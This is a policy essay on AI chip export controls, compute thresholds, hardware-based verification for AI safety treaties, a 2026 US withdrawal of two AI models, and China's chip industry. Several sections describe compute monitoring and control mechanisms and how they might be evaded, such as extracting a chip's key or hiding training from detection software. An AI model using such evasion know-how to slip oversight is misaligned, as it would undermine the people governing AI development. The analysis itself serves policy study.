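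Checking what customers do is also difficult. A cloud company can count processors and hours without reading anyone's data. A thousand chips that run at full speed for three months and constantly exchange data are probably training a model, but this pattern doesn't show whether the model recommends products or finds weaknesses in software. To find out, the company would have to inspect code and data that its customers want to keep secret, and many businesses would refuse to use a service that did this.

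The company running the data centre also has a financial reason to ask customers fewer questions. At $3 an hour per processor (a price invented for this example), renting out 1,000 processors continuously brings in about $26 million a year, which a company that asks too many questions could lose to a less strict competitor. Uniform rules weaken this incentive, but only for companies that still need American chips.

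### Checking where a chip is

Another approach is to use the chip itself to help verify its location. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a version in the House. As introduced, the bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require that advanced chips have location verification before export. Licensed exporters would have to report credible evidence that a chip had been moved, passed to another user or tampered with.

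One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a trusted server. The server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond of the round trip. If a chip in Johor replies to a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, it is no more than about 200 kilometres away. It can't be in southern China, roughly 2,500 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds.

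A smuggler can delay a chip's answer but can't make the signal travel faster, so it is hard to make a distant chip seem close. The smuggler could still try to extract the chip's secret key and use it on a computer in Johor. Slow networks can make an honest owner's chip seem further away than it is, so a late answer justifies an inspection but doesn't prove smuggling.

Location checks would have been useful in the Megaspeed investigations, where officials wanted to know whether chips had left their declared sites. But they do not address remote access, because a check on a chip in Johor gives the same result whether its user is in Kuala Lumpur or Beijing.

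Owners reasonably object on privacy grounds that a register of chip locations would reveal where companies and allied governments keep their most valuable computers. Nvidia has also argued that built-in tracking and remote shutdown functions would give hackers a new way to attack its products. That concern is stronger for a shutdown function than for a location check, which only requires the chip to answer a message. The bill as introduced requires only the location check, but it also orders a study of further security mechanisms, so buyers can't be sure that it won't lead to further requirements.

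In July 2025, before Congress had passed a tracking requirement, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The regulator published no evidence of one, and China had an industrial reason to steer buyers towards domestic chips. Still, a Chinese bank or ministry could reasonably worry about hardware that responds to a server under another government's control.

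As a compromise, Nvidia later offered optional software that data-centre operators can use to monitor their chips and see where they are. An honest owner could use it to find missing chips, but a smuggler has no reason to install it.

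## Can AI safety rules rely on the same hardware controls?

AI safety laws try to prevent serious harm from powerful models, and several identify those models by the amount of computation used to train them. Above a set amount, called a compute threshold, the law places duties on the model's developer. Although these laws don't restrict chips, a regulator checking whether a company has crossed a threshold needs much the same information as an export control officer: who has the chips, how many there are, and how long they run.

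### How many chips a legal threshold represents

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses a systemic risk, once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations in total (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The developer must then assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents, but can contest the classification by showing that the model's capabilities don't justify it.

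California and New York set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, the level President Biden used in his 2023 order. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. California counts the computation a developer uses for later modifications as well as for the original training run. The California law's heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

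The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) have an annex on estimating training compute. The draft version offered two methods, according to Mondaq. The hardware-based method multiplies four numbers:

operations = chips × seconds × peak operations per second × share of peak speed achieved.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 Nvidia H200s using 16-bit numbers. Each chip can perform about 990 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, half its 8-bit speed. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume they achieve 40% of their peak. Together they would perform about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and reach a total of 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days.

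| H200s at 40% of peak | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 292 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 292 days |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days |

The result depends heavily on details that only the developer knows. Training with 8-bit numbers could halve the 29 days, while running at 30% of peak speed instead of 40% would increase them to 39.

The other method works from the model's architecture. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters (the numbers a model learns) by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, and then by six. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 4.2 trillion tokens would therefore take 6 × 400 billion × 4.2 trillion operations, or just over 10²⁵. A regulator with both estimates could compare them and would have reason to ask questions if they differed greatly.

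Even an accurate count of training compute becomes a worse guide to risk as the technology changes. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold catches more models each year. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would need only 10²⁵ after about two years at the slow end, or less than seven months at the fast end. Developers can also let a finished model compute for longer on each answer, which a training threshold doesn't count.

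Some researchers want the EU to raise its training-compute threshold to 10²⁶ floating-point operations. That would spare developers of ordinary models some paperwork, but it would also exempt the efficient models that cause the problem. Thresholds are probably most useful for selecting which models to examine more closely, with any further steps based on tests of the models themselves.

### Who checks the developer's figure?

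Developers currently measure their own training compute. Once a company's model meets the EU threshold, or the company expects it to, the company has two weeks to notify the Commission and must include its compute estimate and method (PPC Land). Ansari, a computing researcher at the University of Chester, compared the EU act, Biden's order and the UK's voluntary testing arrangements, and found that none included an independent technical way to check that a reported figure was right or that a company had reported all its training runs.

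A chip registry would help with this by giving each advanced chip an identifier and recording who held it, from the factory until its destruction. A regulator could then work out the most computation a company could have done. If the registry showed that a developer had only ever had 1,000 H200s, the regulator could be fairly sure that it hadn't crossed 10²⁶, since that would take eight years. But the registry couldn't show that a company with 100,000 chips had crossed the threshold, because the chips might have spent the month running finished models.

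Many developers rent their chips, so the regulator would also need the cloud company's records. In the example above, reaching 10²⁵ takes about 7 million chip-hours. At an illustrative price of $3 per chip-hour, that would cost $21 million, an amount that would be hard to overlook. Ansari reports that software can also use power and network data to distinguish AI training from other computing with 95% accuracy. However, that result comes from cooperative conditions, and nobody has systematically tested how accurate the software is when a customer tries to hide training.

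Export control produces similar records, and customs data can reveal unusual trade through third countries. But a safety regulator in Brussels or Sacramento has no general right to see BIS's licence files. Much of the information about chips that matter to both regimes therefore stays with export control authorities.

### Treaties that start at the chip factory

A country's laws apply only to developers who do business there. Researchers worried about catastrophic risks have therefore proposed international agreements. Many of these start with chip production, because a treaty body could monitor a few factories more easily than thousands of software teams.

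Ansari describes two such plans from 2025. Haydn Belfield proposed a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, along with an international agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues proposed a global "pause button", with chip registries, limits on the computation a chip will perform without permission, and production controls like those for medicines.

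Barnett sets out a more detailed version, based on a draft agreement that he and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute helped to develop. Governments would:

- ban training runs above a compute threshold,
- move every large cluster of AI chips into monitored data centres,
- track chip production so that new chips go only to those centres,
- restrict research that would make the threshold ineffective,
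- let other countries verify all of this.

People could go on using existing models, which the plan assumes aren't catastrophically dangerous. Barnett concentrates on training because it is much easier to detect. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 processors to train, but a cluster of a few processors can run it afterwards. Deleting a dangerous model wouldn't solve the problem, since a government can't prove to a rival that it has destroyed every copy.

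The plan would depend on controls that already exist for other reasons. Dutch and American officials restrict lithography machines to slow China's military and its chip industry. A treaty body could use the same restrictions to prevent new chip factories in countries that refuse inspection. The same offices would license the same machines, but approval would depend on whether the buyer accepts monitoring rather than whether the buyer is a rival.

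Supporters of hardware controls often cite nuclear arms control as a precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union deeply distrusted each other but still allowed intrusive inspections under the START treaties. The comparison is helpful but limited, because nuclear material gives off radiation that border guards can detect, while a chip looks like any other electronics. The IAEA also works with the consent of the countries it inspects and can't switch off a reactor remotely, whereas some chip proposals would let an authority do that to a data centre.

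### Which mechanisms already work?

Monitoring hardware isn't always ready to install, though policy papers often write as if it were. Ansari reviewed the research from 2022 to 2026 and sorted the proposals into 20 mechanisms: seven for monitoring what chips do, six for verifying claims about them and seven for enforcing rules. He graded each by how close it is to working. Some mechanisms have more than one grade because a simple version is ready and a secure one isn't.

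| Grade | What it means | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working systems or prototypes exist | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, physical inspection, export controls |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Customer identity checks, chip registries, location checks by software |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Counting operations inside the chip, proof of training, hardware off-switches |
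| Speculative | An idea without a clear way to build it | Training runs that need several governments' cryptographic approval |

In April, Ansari rated checks on who owns a data centre's customers as near-term, but BIS's November 2026 rule already requires many data centres to make them.

His main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are among the least mature. A national regulator can demand records and punish a company that lies, but a treaty body has to convince governments that don't trust one another and that may control the buildings, staff and records.

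Nvidia's H100 chip already has counters that track its operations, but engineers designed them for finding faults, so a hostile owner could interfere with them. One alternative is to seal the AI chip in a case with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. This would be easier to protect, but nobody has built such a case for an AI chip, and published designs don't yet show how much it would slow the chip down.

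Proof of training would let inspectors check a developer's account of how it trained a model. The developer would save copies of the model at intervals during training, with a record of the data it used between them. Inspectors would repeat the training for a few of those intervals and check whether they got the same result. This would take far less computing power than repeating the whole run. However, current methods aren't provably secure and don't yet work at the scale of a frontier model.

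Ansari proposes that monitoring hardware meet the standard nuclear inspectors use, under which tampering doesn't have to be impossible but should leave evidence that someone can find later. That seems a sensible aim for a treaty, because a government that broke the seals on thousands of chips would risk exposure even if the tampering worked.

The mismatch is only partial. Ansari names six mechanisms as the core of a treaty system. Four of them need research: counting operations, proof of training, the sealed second processor and off-switches. Physical inspection is possible now, and governments already restrict chipmaking tools, so a weaker treaty could start with those two. The grades come from one researcher's reading of published work, and no panel of engineers checked them. Chipmakers or intelligence agencies may also have made more progress than they have published.

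Time is the other constraint. Ansari relies on an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop these mechanisms, and another 4 years to put them in enough of the world's chips. If work had begun in April 2026, the chips would be widespread between late 2031 and early 2034. He expects chipmaking to stay concentrated enough for governments to impose such designs only until sometime between 2032 and 2036. These dates are uncertain, but even a modest delay could make the research useless for a treaty.

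### Conflicts with trade and industrial policy

Safety monitoring is easier when there are few factories and buyers cooperate. Other regimes that use the same supply chain often undermine both conditions. Governments subsidise new factories to avoid depending on Taiwan, and export bans give the excluded country a reason to build its own.

If TSMC opens a plant in Arizona, inspectors have another building to visit, but monitoring is hardly more difficult because the company, its records and its toolmakers stay the same. A new chipmaker in a country that refuses inspection is much worse for a treaty, even if it makes far fewer chips. Subsidies to existing companies in cooperative countries may therefore make safety monitoring only slightly harder, while a ban that speeds up a rival's chip industry could make it much harder.

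For a safety treaty, the number of chips that escape monitoring matters more than the percentage. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the world has 20 million chips as fast as the H200 and a treaty body tracks 99% of them. The other 1% is 200,000 chips, enough to perform 10²⁶ operations in about 15 days at 40% of peak speed if somebody gathered them in one place. Smuggling is a problem for export control because the wrong country gets the chips, and for a safety treaty because nobody knows where they are.

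Officials in the two regimes therefore view remote access differently. An export control officer may regard a Chinese developer's rented chips in Malaysia as a loophole. A safety monitor would much rather have those chips in a known Malaysian data centre than in an unknown building. Barnett recommends that governments limit direct sales to small buyers and promote cloud access instead, which would concentrate chips in places that are easy to monitor. Competition authorities might well object, because small companies would then depend more heavily on a few cloud providers.

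The hardest conflict concerns China's cooperation. Barnett expects a treaty to rest on an agreement between the United States and China, with each bringing in its allies. The current export controls aim to keep China behind, and its government has little reason to open its data centres to inspectors from a country that won't sell it the best chips. American negotiators could offer to relax the controls in return for inspections, but security officials would have to agree that gaining a safety measure was worth giving up a security measure.

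### The case for keeping chipmaking concentrated

Barnett argues that governments should protect the concentrated supply chain as an asset, because they may one day want to stop AI development and many current trends could take away that option. He isn't asking them to stop now.

Barnett first lists 15 ways of losing that option, including untracked hardware, better algorithms, the release of a dangerous model and a refusal by major powers to accept inspections. Several make others worse. For instance, if many chips are untracked, each improvement in algorithms lets people do more with those chips. Barnett then argues that nobody can identify a point of no return in advance, because nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many or what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Waiting for a clear warning is therefore risky, while early measures would impose relatively small burdens.

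For the supply chain, he recommends export controls that stop chipmaking equipment from spreading to more countries. At a minimum, governments should allow its export only to places likely to comply with a future verification system. He thinks it is much easier to track new chips as they leave a few factories than to find old ones after they have been sold.

The weakness of these measures is the harm they would do, which seems small mainly to a government that expects to need the measures. Toolmakers such as ASML would lose sales, and countries without a chip industry would have to accept that they may never have one. Concentrated chip production also leaves the world exposed to an earthquake or a war in Taiwan, which is a large part of why governments subsidise factories elsewhere.

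Barnett rates the loss of hardware tracking as "difficult" to reverse and reserves "almost impossible" for five other developments: algorithmic progress, new approaches to AI, and the creation, release and autonomous spread of dangerous models. A government with limited political capital might reasonably address those five first. One argument for his approach is that officials already know how to control machines and chips, whereas hardly anyone knows how to do this for ideas.

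Several replies concern who would benefit. Vili Lehdonvirta and colleagues, whose work Ansari discusses, point out that countries in the "Compute South" have less influence over how AI develops, and those in the "Compute Desert" have almost none. If compute becomes the main means of governing AI, countries without advanced data centres will have little say in rules that affect them. A treaty could give them votes and guaranteed access to computing power, but the countries that own the hardware would have to agree.

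A related objection concerns sovereignty. If a country's chips stop working unless a foreign authority renews their licences, that authority has power over the country's hospitals and banks as well as its AI laboratories. Some designers would require a majority of a group of governments to approve before anyone could disable a chip. This would make abuse harder, but nobody has worked out the details, and a country outside the majority might not be reassured.

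The last objection, which Sastry and colleagues also raised, is that concentrated control attracts people who want to misuse it. Barnett treats concentration mainly as something that makes oversight possible, but it also makes oversight valuable to whoever holds power, including a government that cares little about safety. The objection doesn't refute his argument, because a world with no means of restraint could be even more dangerous. But it suggests that governments should decide who may use such a system, and on what evidence, before they build it.

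### How an export control withdrew two AI models

In June 2026, the United States quickly turned a trade power to a safety purpose. The process began with a letter from the Commerce Department, the parent of BIS, to the AI company Anthropic. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the outcome as a "de facto" licensing system for AI models.

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that created a voluntary framework for developers to show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly ruled out any licensing requirement. Just Security noted that a president couldn't lawfully impose one anyway without authority from Congress, under either an existing law or a new one.

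On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, the tool its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had used a year earlier to restrict chip-design software. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or the more powerful Claude Mythos 5, including its own employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours.

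The concern was cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power, had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the government said that this could turn the model into a cyber weapon and that Anthropic refused to fix the fault or withdraw the product. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a narrow technique that found a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find.

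Both sides had an obvious interest in having their own version believed. The Cato Institute (2026) points out that the government's justification rested on verbal evidence, with no report of an expert-led evaluation. Without such a report, outsiders can't judge whether the danger justified the withdrawal.

The legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two powers cited in the letter, one to place interim controls on emerging technologies and the other to stop items reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The second fits poorly with a restriction on all foreigners. Under the letter, online use of a model also counted as an export, contrary to BIS's earlier opinions on remote use. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department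 had exceeded its authority.

A rule about foreigners is also poorly suited to this risk, because an American criminal can misuse a model just as easily. The letter kept the model from everyone only because Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from Americans. If it could have, Americans would have kept full access to a model the government considered dangerous, while some of the foreign researchers who might have repaired its safeguards would have lost access.

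The department eased the restriction on 26 June by letting "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 (Reddie 2026). On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to a group of US organisations that the government had approved, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

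In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for these and future models. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, adds that the Commerce Secretary kept the option of reimposing the controls if the company broke its commitments. A safety law might impose similar duties, but these came from a private negotiation over an export licence.

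Other companies noticed the action against Anthropic. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request, and it reportedly got approval for a broad launch on 8 July. In August the administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework but didn't publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but objects that a president could use secret standards to favour friendly companies or punish hostile ones. The libertarian Cato Institute, which rarely agrees with the Center on regulation, calls the result "a licensing system in disguise".

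Chip controls couldn't have achieved this, because both models already existed and Anthropic was running them on hardware it could lawfully use. The letter worked because the company was American, kept the models on servers it controlled, and complied. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that, for models whose weights are already public, export controls work only at the right chokepoints. Hardware is one possible chokepoint, but a weak one if a few processors are enough to run the model.

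The episode may also have made hardware agreements harder to reach. Some European lawmakers called the US government's power over the models a "kill switch" and took it as a reason for the EU to secure its own AI. A treaty on chip monitoring would need governments like theirs to accept American-designed hardware that reports on its users or stops working without a licence. Those governments have now seen one US department remove two products worldwide in an evening, so they have good reason to ask who would control the hardware.

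## Does repeated use of chip controls weaken them?

The United States has restricted Chinese companies far more often in recent years. It added an average of 10 a year to the Entity List between 2014 and 2018, then 154 in 2023 and 264 in 2024, by CSIS's count, although it listed many of them for helping Russia evade controls. A restriction can achieve its immediate aim and still make later ones less effective. The target may build substitutes, and customers in other countries may redesign their own products to avoid American ones. The licensing office may have more work than it can handle. A government's threats may also lose credibility once it has traded controls away.

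### What China can make for itself

Chinese chipmakers used to buy foreign tools because they worked better, so domestic toolmakers had few customers to learn from. When a restriction takes away the better product, the buyer has a reason to help a domestic supplier fix its faults. Stimson Center's *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* (2024) argues that American controls thereby gave China's chip industry the customers that years of subsidy had failed to win.

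Chinese toolmakers had only 10–15% of their home market before the controls. Their share rose from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025 and has reached 40% in etching and thin-film deposition, according to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. CSIS also cites a projection that Chinese suppliers would take half of the country's AI chip market in 2026. Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, believes the company's Ascend chips have already overtaken Nvidia's in China, though Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026) notes that he gave no figure and didn't explain how Huawei counted.

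Market share is a poor guide here because the two governments have kept most of Nvidia's chips out, so Huawei can lead the market even when it is very short of chips. Production figures are more informative, and Epoch AI has estimated them for 2026. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) reports Reuters' figures on yield, the share of chips from a production line that work. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) reports a production target from the newspaper Nikkei.

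| Measure | China | Comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced in 2026 | Huawei: 1.5 million | Nvidia: 5.9 million | Epoch AI |
| Computing power of those chips | 880,000 H100-equivalents | 23 million H100-equivalents | Epoch AI |
| Transistors per square millimetre, leading process | SMIC: 113 million | TSMC: 224 million | Epoch AI |
| Yield of HBM3E, a recent type of high-bandwidth memory | CXMT: 20–30% | SK hynix: about 70% | Popa |
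| Output of 7- and 5-nanometre wafers | Under 20,000 | Target: 100,000 in one to two years | TrendForce |

The wafer figure is the least certain. The research firm SemiAnalysis gives a much higher estimate of SMIC's capacity for chips at 7 nanometres and below, with 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. Factories don't always run at capacity, which may explain part of the difference. The disagreement matters little for AI chips in 2026, because Huawei runs out of memory before it runs out of processors.

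At a yield of 25%, CXMT must process almost three times as much silicon as SK hynix to get the same number of working chips. In tests, its HBM3E also performed more like the previous generation. By Epoch AI's estimate, only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 probably use slower, more ordinary memory. The remaining 510,000 or so, about a third of Huawei's output, are weak evidence of self-sufficiency because they depend on foreign memory that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled. The stockpile should run out this year.

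The production figures don't support the conclusion in the journal American Affairs that the American chokepoint strategy has failed. Without EUV machines, SMIC can't get beyond roughly 5-nanometre chips this decade, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. If Huawei could use only Chinese memory, its output would be around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Scientists in Shenzhen have reportedly built an EUV prototype with parts from old ASML machines, but Epoch AI doesn't expect China to produce advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

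Chinese buyers also still want American chips. Huawei's Ascend 910C had sold out by August, but Liang (2026) reports in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* that domestic chips couldn't fully replace the H200. The large orders for Nvidia's weaker graphics cards also suggest continued demand.

Controls on chips and controls on chipmaking tools seem to affect the switch to Chinese chips differently. A chip ban sends customers to Huawei. In September, Huawei and three other Chinese designers raised their prices by 20–50%, though higher memory costs absorbed some of the extra revenue. Huawei already sells every chip it can make, so more customers wouldn't increase its output this year, which restrictions on tools and memory limit. The American lever over chips will probably last longer if the controls on tools hold.

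### Did the controls cause China's progress?

China wanted its own chip industry long before the United States restricted AI chips. Its first strategy papers on dependence date from 2009, according to the Stimson Center. A national policy followed in 2014, with an investment fund that raised about $20 billion at first and another $32 billion later. CSIS puts total public funding since then at about $150 billion. The government wanted domestic suppliers to meet 70% of China's chip demand by the end of 2025, but they met only about 30%.

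This history supports two readings. China might have made the same progress without the controls, since investments in factories and engineers take years to produce results. But domestic toolmakers gained little ground through 2021, despite seven years of support, and gained much more after 2022. CSIS takes the change as evidence that the controls led to progress that decades of industrial policy had not produced.

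Comparing conditions before and after the controls can't settle this, because other things changed too. Demand for AI chips rose enormously, which would have helped any company able to make them. The Chinese government reportedly told telecom operators to remove foreign chips from their networks by 2027 and told other companies to buy domestic tools. Those orders may have been a reaction to the controls or a continuation of earlier policy.

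Timing can also make the controls look more effective than they were. CSIS notes that China's chip output fell by 9.8% in 2022 after the United States imposed controls. But the controls began in October, so they can't explain most of that year's fall.

Another explanation is that the controls had too many gaps. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours stricter controls, points to the help Chinese factories still got from ASML and Tokyo Electron. On this view, tighter rules would have slowed China's progress.

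One way to separate these explanations is to compare tools that foreign companies can still sell to China with tools they can't. CSIS thinks the recent gains mostly came from equipment for older generations of chips, where foreign suppliers face fewer restrictions. If so, Chinese factories switched suppliers largely where they could still buy foreign tools. Government orders or fear of future controls could explain that, but an actual lack of foreign tools explains it less well.

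### Can the licensing office keep up?

New controls generate licence applications that BIS staff must review. In the 2023 fiscal year, BIS processed nearly 38,000 applications in an average of 38 days. *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg report carried by Transport Topics, cites industry figures showing that chip licences for allies such as Canada and Japan took 76 days by the first half of 2025. BIS had lost 101 employees since 2024, or 19% of its staff, while taking on the investigations behind President Trump's tariffs on cars, steel and other goods.

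CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* surveyed American technology exporters between January and March 2026. It found that 56% reported average waits of more than 180 days, twice the 90 days the regulations allow, and that 54% had lost business or contracts because of delays.

The sample was small. Three industry associations distributed the survey, 41 people responded, and 31 gave substantive answers. Some of those 31 skipped questions, so the two percentages probably represent 15 companies out of 27 and 14 out of 26. If two companies had answered differently, either figure would have moved by more than seven points. CSIS acknowledges that the associations' members have an interest in faster licensing, and that companies with bad experiences were more likely to reply. About two-thirds of respondents were in the chip industry, and nobody could check the answers.

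The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated American Export Licensing Regime Eroding Competitiveness With China* also surveyed 31 respondents and found delays of several months. This survey adds little independent support, because the council represents companies that want to trade with China. BIS's own conduct is better evidence. According to S&P Global, in April 2026 BIS gave chip designers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and other allied countries eight more months to apply for approved status, saying it needed more time to process applications.

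Overload is only one possible cause of the delays. The number of licences BIS processed fell by about 25% in 2025, which a person familiar with the bureau attributed partly to a 15% fall in applications and a 43-day government shutdown. If BIS did no licensing during the shutdown and never caught up, those two could account for the whole drop, since 85% of the usual applications over 88% of the year comes to 75% of the usual total. But some companies may have stopped applying because of the delays, and the shutdown came in the autumn, so it can't have caused the slow decisions in the first half of the year.

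Senior officials also held applications back. BIS suspended licensing for months in early 2025, and its head, Jeffrey Kessler, later insisted on the power to review and veto nearly every licence, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg. The person familiar with the bureau denied that tighter control had caused a backlog. Several companies told CSIS that their applications for China were at the last stage, waiting for a policy decision. The median wait was 210 days for the 20 companies that named China as a main market and 135 days for the other seven. Hiring more licensing officers would do little to speed up applications that are waiting for Kessler's review.

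### Will customers elsewhere switch?

A company outside China may choose a supplier that doesn't need American permission, even if the controls aren't aimed at that company. In the CSIS survey, 62% of respondents said delays had damaged relationships with customers, and some said customers were looking for suppliers outside the American licensing system. A fifth of respondents were restructuring their businesses to avoid certain controlled categories. In the Business Council's survey, 82% said a Chinese or other non-American supplier could take the delayed order, according to Foreign Policy in Focus.

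These accounts all come from sellers, who may prefer to blame the licensing office when they lose an order to a cheaper competitor. Also, a supplier that could fill an order hasn't necessarily done so.

There is little sign of such switching in AI chips so far. Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to July 2026 was $96.2 billion, more than double the year before, although it sold very little to Chinese data centres. Huxiu also reports that Huawei has no plans for a full expansion abroad while it can't meet demand at home. Xu expects the worldwide shortage to last until about 2029, and longer in China. A data-centre company in Brazil that wants to avoid American chips therefore has few alternatives.

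Customers have more choice in chipmaking tools, where Japanese and Dutch companies compete with American ones. But the foreign direct product rule covers so many foreign machines that a toolmaker outside the exempt countries would struggle to escape it by redesigning its machines. Factories also keep their tools for decades, so if the controls have begun to change which tools customers choose, the change may not appear in sales figures for years.

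### What happens to threats after a deal

A threat to cut off supplies works only if the other side expects the government to carry it out. CSIS argues that the United States damaged this expectation in the 2025 bargains over rare earths and chip software by giving up measures it had described as essential to security. Allies now worry that they will adopt a costly control and be "left holding the bag" when Washington drops its own. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds that frequent changes make it hard for the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan to plan.

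A brief restriction can push its target to develop a replacement while denying it very little. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a Chinese chip designer would lose 10 if the United States cut off its software for good, and could develop a replacement for 3. It should pay for the replacement once it thinks the chance of a permanent cut-off is above 30%. A restriction that lasts a few weeks might deny it hardly any software but raise its estimate from 10% to 40%. Washington would gain a concession, but the designer would build the replacement and the same threat wouldn't work again. China's continued funding of local design software after the 2025 restriction fits this pattern.

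But the 2025 deals also suggest that the threats worked, and a government that lifts a restriction after getting what it asked for has done what it promised. Allies are also reluctant for other reasons. The Dutch government would probably oppose the MATCH Act even if the United States had never used a control as a bargaining tool.

CSIS also said that since the truce the United States had effectively stopped all new controls that might affect China. BIS showed that it could still act with its remote access rule in November 2026. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, worries more about the controls Washington has relaxed, and thinks it may be giving up a long-term advantage for short-term stability. The case for lost credibility rests mainly on judgements like these, since nobody has measured how much Chinese or allied officials believe American threats.

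### Do better algorithms make hardware matter less?

Chatham House argues that chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint because developers can get more out of the hardware they have. Its main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a highly competitive model at a much lower cost than its American rivals by managing memory better and training on synthetic data.

Better algorithms can let a rival reach a dangerous ability despite chip controls, even if the country with more chips keeps its lead. Suppose country A has 25 units of compute and country B has one. An improvement that makes every chip ten times as useful gives them the equivalent of 250 and 10, so A still has 25 times as much. But if the ability required 5 units before the improvement, B couldn't reach it then and now can. The usual reply, that better algorithms also help whoever has more chips, therefore works if the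 controls aim to keep a lead, but not if they aim to stop a rival from ever reaching a particular ability.

The lead also looks smaller when measured in time. At the rates of algorithmic progress Barnett cites, a developer that had one twenty-fifth of its rival's compute but learned of new methods immediately would reach the same level about three years later at the slowest rate, or nine months later at the fastest.

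Some improvements could help one side more than the other. Huawei is especially short of fast memory, so a method that let models run well on slower memory would let it make more useful chips. Epoch AI raises this possibility but notes that it would also ease Nvidia's limits. Nvidia is short of memory too, and is reducing the memory specifications of next year's flagship chip.

Chinese models are much closer to American ones than Huawei's chips are to Nvidia's, so the controls haven't prevented Chinese developers from building strong models. The controls may still have had an effect, since nobody knows what those developers would have built with unlimited access to Nvidia's chips.

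DeepSeek's success also doesn't show that Chinese chips have replaced American ones. According to Epoch AI, when DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it couldn't complete a training run even with Huawei's engineers there to help, and it went back to Nvidia. Its success is therefore stronger evidence that it used American chips well than that China can do without them.

Comparing finished models also ignores much of what compute is used for. Developers also need chips to run experiments and serve customers, so one with few chips might match a rival's model but offer it to far fewer people. Chatham House argues that spreading AI through the economy now matters as much as building the best model first. This argument weakens its case against chip controls, because widespread use needs a lot of hardware.

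### Which chokepoint will last longer?

China's control of rare earths can weaken in the same ways. Camba (2026) argues in *The Burn and the Choke* that American control of chips will last longer. He thinks rare-earth restrictions do most of their damage early, then raise prices enough to make new mines and refineries profitable. They also hurt China's own magnet makers. One benchmark price inside China rose by about 40% in August 2025 after a disruption to shipments.

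His best argument is that China faces a much harder technical problem in replacing EUV lithography machines than other countries face in replacing Chinese rare earths. Western companies developed the main methods of refining rare earths decades ago, and Australia, Brazil and the United States have large deposits. The main obstacles to production outside China have been cheap Chinese imports, local opposition and a lack of funding. But nobody outside ASML has yet made EUV lithography work in a factory.

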